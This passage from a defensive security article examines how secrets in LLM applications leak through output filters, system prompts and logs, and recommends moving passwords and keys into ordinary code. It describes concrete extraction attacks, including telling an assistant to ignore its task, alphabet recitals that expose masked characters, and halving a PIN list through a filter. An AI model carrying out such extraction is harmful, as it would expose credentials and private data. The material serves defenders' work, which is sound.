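The paper attributes much of the leak to suppression, a model's tendency to avoid the value it is protecting. Like a character-altering filter, suppression leaves gaps that point to the secret, but these gaps are statistical, so the protected value appears less often than expected rather than never. A detailed secrecy policy made the leak worse. The decoder identified 64% of Claude's digits under a long policy and 5% under a single terse line, compared with 10% for guessing. Replacing flagged replies doesn't prevent this leak, because replies that leak this way don't trigger the filter.

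A user can also detect the dummy prompt from the content of the reply. In the word-limit experiment, the user told the email assistant to ignore its task and repeat one sentence, which any chatbot would do in the same way. If the user also asks it to introduce itself, the email assistant describes its work with emails when the guess is wrong, but a right guess brings a replacement from a general assistant with no information about the email service. A developer who only needs to hide a password can avoid this by copying the real system prompt and changing just the password. This doesn't work when the instructions themselves are secret, because the two personas then have to differ somewhere.

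Writing a second reply also causes a delay that a user could measure. To hide it, the application could write both replies at once for every message and wait until both are finished before showing either. This would double the computation and rule out streaming. For streamed replies, Jiang and colleagues suggest that the application check the text as the model writes it and switch to the dummy prompt as soon as it detects a leak. But by then the user has already seen the beginning of the reply, and even "The password is b7" is a serious leak.

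### Changes to all text and random changes

Simpler measures also partly follow the rule. Changing all text in the same way, as RSLLM did by converting Llama 2's replies to lowercase, adds no leak, but it hides only the information it removes, in this case capitalization.

Random changes protect a secret less than they appear to. Suppose a filter masks all six characters of the password b7Kq2x and also masks each of the other 56 letters and digits with a probability of one half. If the user has the model recite the alphabet and digits once, about 34 characters come back masked, and the user can't tell which six are in the password. But any character that appears unmasked even once is not in the password. After ten recitals, the chance that even one of the 56 has been masked every time is about 5%. The random masking delays the attacker by nine messages and hides about half of the letters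 and digits in every reply.

The cover fails because the filter still treats the password's characters differently, and repetition reveals the difference. Masking every character with the same probability would remove this difference, but it would also let half of the password through whenever the model stated the password.

### Randomised response

Deciding at random whether to answer at all does give a guarantee. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, adapt randomised response, which survey researchers use to protect people who answer embarrassing questions. The application releases the model's reply with probability t and otherwise returns a safe text, such as an empty reply. The choice depends on neither the reply nor the secret, so an empty reply reveals nothing.

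The probability comes from the leak the developer is willing to accept:

```
t = acceptable leakage per reply / worst possible leakage per reply
```

If the result is above 1, the application always answers. Over k messages, the expected leakage is at most k times the acceptable amount, unless the replies depend on one another in ways that reveal more, in which case the bound needs an extra term.

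The paper is about dangerous knowledge such as weapons design, but the calculation also works for a password. The worst reply contains the full password, b7Kq2x, and leaks 35.7 bits. The application could answer only about one message in 36 to keep the average leak at one bit per reply, or about one in 3,570 to keep the average total at one bit over 100 messages.

The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because it limits only an average. With a limit of one bit per reply, a message that always makes the model state the password has a 2.8% chance of getting the whole password through the filter. An attacker who sent it 100 times would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once.

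Glukhov and colleagues prove that this method reduces the chatbot's usefulness in proportion to t. They did not test it on a running system; their experiments measured an attack that splits a forbidden question into harmless ones. They also prove a limit for every defence with such a guarantee. The limit is severe when honest users want the same knowledge as attackers, which is often true of chemistry but rarely of the application's password. When randomised response protects a password, the loss of usefulness therefore comes from treating every message alike, and a more selective defence could avoid it.

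### Query limits and new secrets

If a developer can't remove a leak, they can limit how often an attacker can use it. Each reply from a filter with only two visible outcomes can at most double the attacker's chance of guessing the secret. To keep that chance below one in a million, the application could allow 15 replies for a random six-character password and 75 for a random 16-character key. These limits hold for any yes-or-no filter, however loose its trigger, but not for leaks through wording or timing. They don't help with a filter that alters characters, because a single reply leaks most of what such a filter can reveal.

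Replies have to be limited per secret rather than per user. A limit of fifteen replies per account offers little protection if an attacker can open ten accounts that share the same secret. On a busy service, a single limit shared by all users would shut out honest customers within minutes, so the developer has to replace the secret when the limit is reached or give each account its own secret.

Replacing the code often slows an attacker who searches at random only somewhat. The earlier rough estimate for recovering a 16-character code from a model that refuses fragments of it was about 6,700 messages, or just under two hours at one per second. If the developer replaces the code every hour, about a third of attacks would still finish in time, because some find their first fragment early. An attacker who started again with each new code would succeed after about three hours on average. The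 main benefit is that the stolen code would stop working within the hour.

Replacing the secret also leaves the filter's rule unchanged, so attackers can reuse what they have learned about the rule. Some secrets can't be replaced, such as a person's name or a company's maximum discount.

### Decoys

Debenedetti and colleagues report that all three winning defence teams put decoys in their system prompts. Hestia labelled one of its decoys the "first secret", expecting attackers to ask for the first secret in the prompt. WreckTheLine listed five strings in a row and told the model that each was the real one. RSLLM told the model to give out a false secret whenever someone asked for the true one.

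Decoys fit the design rule well, because an application could hand out a random string without knowing the secret. They failed in the contest because they never changed. Attackers noticed that the same strings came back however they phrased the request, concluded that these were false, and told the model to ignore them until another string appeared. Hestia concluded that decoys are not robust but may be less brittle than defences that try to anticipate every attack.

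Better decoys would look exactly like the secret, change whenever it changed, and be filtered the same way. An attacker who extracted all the strings would then have to guess among them. The contest allowed ten guesses, which is enough to try the secret and all five of WreckTheLine's decoys. A developer who allows ten guesses would need 99 decoys to keep the attacker's chance of success to 10%.

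## Keeping the secret away from both the model and the filter

The most reliable way to prevent these leaks is to avoid giving the secret to either the model or the filter. Many applications work just as well without it.

### OWASP's advice

OWASP tells developers not to treat a system prompt as a secret or rely on it for security. It regards a leaked prompt as mostly a symptom of an earlier mistake, such as putting a database password in the prompt or relying on the model to enforce user permissions listed there. OWASP recommends moving secrets to systems that the model can't access directly. It also recommends checking permissions with ordinary code, because code applies a rule the same way every time and leaves a record for auditors.

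The August edition of OWASP's list of risks (OWASP, 2026) extends its advice beyond the system prompt. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced with OWASP, the entry on "hidden context exposure" includes developer instructions, tool descriptions and policy text. Developers should assume that users can discover all of it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports similar advice on prompt injection, which is to assume that someone will eventually get past the model's instructions and to limit what the model can do and where its output can go.

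The entry ranks eighth of ten, one place lower than before. The rank is a poor measure of how often such leaks happen, because community votes made up 75% of the score, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide from the security training company HackerDNA.

### What the audit of 363 models adds

The best evidence for this advice is the audit by Serpa and colleagues, in which 296 of 363 models disclosed a planted code at least once. The share is 86% after excluding the 17 models that were unavailable or didn't work with text.

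Relying on a newer model to protect the secret is risky. The 50 models that answered without disclosing the code include Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5, but GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all disclosed it, so upgrading from GPT-5 could have made an application less secure. A variant of MiMo-v2.6-pro also disclosed the code, although MiMo-v2.6-pro itself never did. Only exact copies of the code counted as disclosure, so a model that gave away half of it, or an encoded version, could still be among the 50.

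The audit doesn't show that the 296 models would leak a real credential. The system prompt described the string only as a secret code, and some models might be more careful with something labelled as a bank password or a patient record. The test applications also had no output filter, tools or documents. But a developer deciding where to keep a password doesn't need a precise leak rate, because a single leak compromises the password.

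### A password checked by ordinary code

Suppose a chatbot gives customers access to their accounts after they enter a password. In the weak design, the system prompt contains the password and the model decides whether the customer's entry matches. In a better design, the application shows a password box outside the chat and sends the entry to a short function:

```
check_password(session, entry):
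    account = session.account
    if account.failures >= 10:
        return "locked"
    if hash(entry) == account.stored_hash:
        account.failures = 0
        session.unlocked = true
        return "correct"
    account.failures = account.failures + 1
    return "wrong"
```

The function stores a hash, a scrambled form of the password, so even the checking code has no readable copy. The model receives only the result of the check.

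The function also unlocks the session, and every tool that accesses the account checks `session.unlocked` before doing anything else. If the model decided whether to unlock the session, a user could try to persuade it that "wrong" meant "correct". The user enters the password in a separate box because a password typed into the chat would become part of the model's input and probably of the application's logs.

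Each attempt still gives the user a yes-or-no answer, so the function counts failures. Ten guesses at a random six-character password have about a 1 in 5.7 billion chance of success. Ten guesses at a four-digit PIN have a 1 in 1,000 chance, so an attacker who tried ten PINs on each of 1,000 accounts could expect to open one. Short PINs also need a limit across accounts, for example on attempts from one device. A temporary lock is usually better than a permanent one, which would let a stranger shut customers out by entering wrong passwords.

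Comparing hashes also avoids a timing leak. A function that compares the passwords themselves one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch takes slightly longer for each correct character. An attacker who could measure the difference could work out the password from left to right.

### An API key held by the tool that uses it

An API key is a string that a program sends to an outside service to show that it may use the service. Code can't only compare an API key and return a result, because the service has to receive the key. But the model doesn't need the key, because it can describe the request and another program can add the key.

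*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes this arrangement for AI agents in healthcare. The agent runs in an isolated environment that contains no keys. A helper program running next to it holds them all. To call Anthropic's service, for example, the agent sends the helper a request without a key. The helper adds the key, forwards the request and returns the response. An attacker who takes over the agent can send requests through the helper but can't copy the key.

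*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) narrows this access further. Instead of a general ability to send requests, its helper gives the agent specific actions that it can't pass on to anyone else. The paper describes a working prototype and a plan to test it against prompt injection and tool misuse.

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) provides some direct evidence that the separation works. It reports tests of a product called Corvic Security Vault, in which the agent's code named the service to call and completed the call without ever holding a reusable key. Unrelated destinations received no key. The tests covered one product in one configuration, and the paper says the remaining risk comes from problems such as excessive permissions and missing human approval.

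The main remaining danger is that an attacker who controls the agent can use a key without seeing it. If the key can read every customer's file, so can the attacker, who can also run up the bill. The developer should therefore give the key as few rights as possible and limit the rate of requests. The helper in *Caging the Agents* limits the rate and sends requests only to approved destinations. Otherwise, an attacker could have the helper send a request containing the key to the attacker's own server.

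The key can also reach the model through a tool's output, for instance in an error message that prints the whole request. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examined skills, which are add-on packages for agents, and found that information exposure accounted for 80.5% of the vulnerable ones. The paper attributes this to agent frameworks that capture whatever a skill prints and insert it into the model's input. It recommends removing anything that looks like a credential before the model reads the output.

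### A customer record fetched with the customer's rights

A customer record is different because the model has to read it to answer questions about it. The developer can still control which records the model receives.

The Barking Iguana tutorial *Preventing Data Exfiltration Through an LLM* redesigns a company assistant that searches personnel and finance documents. The original assistant uses one account that can read everything, and its system prompt contains an instruction to withhold whatever the user isn't allowed to see. An employee without special access asks for a salary band and another team's expenses. In the redesigned version, the search leaves out documents the employee can't open. The expense tool ignores the team named in the request and uses the employee's login to determine which expenses they may see. Even if a prompt completely overrides the model's instructions, the model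 has no salary table or other team's expenses to reveal.

The same rule for an online shop takes a few lines:

```
get_order(session, order_number):
    order = find order where number = order_number
                         and customer = session.customer
    if no order found:
        return "not found"
    return order
```

The model may supply the order number, but the customer's identity must come from the login. The function returns the same answer for an order that doesn't exist and one that belongs to somebody else. If it returned "not allowed" in the second case, users could find out which records exist. On a clinic's website, that could reveal who is a patient.

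Searches can leak in the same way if the application checks access rights too late. HackerDNA warns that searches often cover everyone's documents and remove the forbidden ones afterwards. The number of results, their relevance scores and the response time can then depend on documents that the user never sees. The application should apply the user's access rights before it searches.

The application also has to verify who the user is. Amazon's Bedrock, a service for building AI assistants, can limit a search to documents that a given user may read. As Barking Iguana points out, Bedrock trusts the identity that the application passes to it, so if the application passed on an email address typed into the chat, users could choose whose documents to read.

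A customer's own record can still reach an outsider if the model also reads text planted by an attacker and can send data elsewhere. HackerDNA repeats the programmer Simon Willison's rule that an agent is in danger when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Removing any one of these closes the most damaging route.

### The copy left in the filter

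Developers who move the secret out of the prompt can easily forget that the output filter may also contain it. If the secret is still in the filter's settings, attackers can work it out from the characters the filter alters.

The filter can also let an attacker get around the new limit on attempts, because the checking function doesn't count guesses tested in the chat. If the filter blocks any reply containing the right four-digit PIN, an attacker can start with all 10,000 candidates, have the model list half of those remaining each time, and identify the PIN in at most 14 replies.

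A developer might keep the filter in case the PIN reaches the model through a document. Instead, the developer can search the documents for the PIN before the assistant can use them, where no user sees the result. If the search finds a copy, the developer should delete it and change the PIN.

The paired-secret test can confirm that the move is complete. Only the result of the password check should differ between the two secrets. If an alphabet recital or a refusal differs too, some other part of the application still holds the password.

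### Filters that recognise a format

Some filters look for a type of secret instead of one stored value. Suppose a service's keys all consist of "key-" followed by 24 letters and digits. A filter can mask them with one rule:

```
replace   key-[A-Za-z0-9]{24}   with   [KEY]
```

The rule contains no key, so a user who asks the chatbot to repeat a guess gets "[KEY]" whether the guess is right or wrong. The table compares this filter with one that looks for an exact copy of the real key.

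| Text in the model's reply | Filter holding the real key | Filter knowing only the format |
|---|---|---|
| The real key | Masked | Masked |
| A wrong guess in the right format | Unchanged | Masked |
| A different service's key | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| The real key spelled backwards | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| The password b7Kq2x | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The second row shows the advantage of the format rule: only the filter holding the key confirms a correct guess. The format rule reveals the key's format, but services often publish that anyway. Another advantage of the rule is that it protects keys the developer doesn't know about, such as one a colleague pasted into a manual.

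Its weakness is that many secrets have no distinctive format. A rule that masked every string of six letters or digits would catch b7Kq2x, but also "letter" and "France". Requiring a lowercase letter, a capital and a digit would exclude those words, but it would miss about 41% of random six-character passwords. No format rule would recognise a confidential discount or a sentence from a disciplinary record. Barking Iguana gives the example of a request for "the third figure in that table", which a filter won't reliably catch.

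Filters may also skip some places where a secret can appear. According to Barking Iguana, Bedrock's personal data filter doesn't block or mask anything in tool results or in the arguments the model sends to tools. A developer who wants to clean tool output, as *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* recommends, would have to pass that text through a filter separately.

Format rules sometimes mask harmless text, such as an example key in a tutorial. A developer might try to prevent this by checking each key with the service and masking only the ones that work. That would bring back the oracle, because the masking would show an attacker which guessed keys are valid.

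### Confidential text that must reach the model

Some applications need confidential text to produce their replies. A support chatbot needs its instructions, and an assistant can't summarise a contract without reading it. Such applications would be useless if every secret were kept from the model.

Developers can often make this text less dangerous to disclose. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* gives the example of a prompt that sends users with the tier code GOLD_42A to a premium service. Someone who extracts the code can try to pass as a premium customer. If ordinary software looks up each user's tier from their account instead, knowing the code doesn't help an attacker. SecureFlag also advises giving the model only the tools a task needs and leaving details of roles and permissions out of the tool descriptions.

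A business limit can also move into code. The model proposes a discount, and the code rejects anything above 15%. Customers can still find the limit by asking for slightly more each time, and a company may lose money once they all know to ask for 15%. But nobody can get 40% by persuading the model. Hiding the limit completely would be nearly impossible, since it affects what customers are offered.

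That leaves text that is valuable in itself, such as negotiating advice or carefully written instructions that a competitor would like to copy. An output filter can make this text harder to copy, but it can't remove every trace of it. Even lists of random numbers revealed PINs in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*. The developer should include only the parts needed for the current task and decide whether the business could tolerate their disclosure. If it couldn't, the text belongs in an application whose users are all allowed to read it.

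### Choosing a filter as a second layer

Output filters are still useful against accidental leaks. A policy document may contain an employee's phone number, or a tool may print a key in an error message. The user in these cases isn't trying to probe the filter, so a simple format rule will often catch the leak. Serpa and colleagues also recommend filtering output and monitoring conversations, alongside fixed checks on any action with serious consequences.

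The visible part of the filter should look for general formats and replace each match with the same marker. If the developer also wants to know when a particular secret escapes, a separate program can search for it after the application has sent the reply. That program should alert staff without changing the reply, delaying the next one or ending the session. Because it won't stop the first disclosure, it suits keys and passwords that staff can replace quickly, but is much less useful for medical records.

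Confidential instructions have no standard format, so the filter has to compare replies with the text itself. It should react to long passages instead of short fragments, and the application should replace a blocked reply with one generated without access to the confidential text. This approach still has the leaks that affect PromptKeeper, but it reveals far less to users than a refusal that appears whenever they guess three words correctly.

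Staff can use logs to investigate what the filter caught and to notice, for example, that one employee keeps asking about salaries. But the logs can also become the easiest place to find the secrets. Barking Iguana notes that Bedrock's logs keep the user's original message even when the filter masks part of it. The developer therefore has to restrict access to the logs as tightly as access to the original data, mask sensitive items when storing them, and delete old entries on a schedule.
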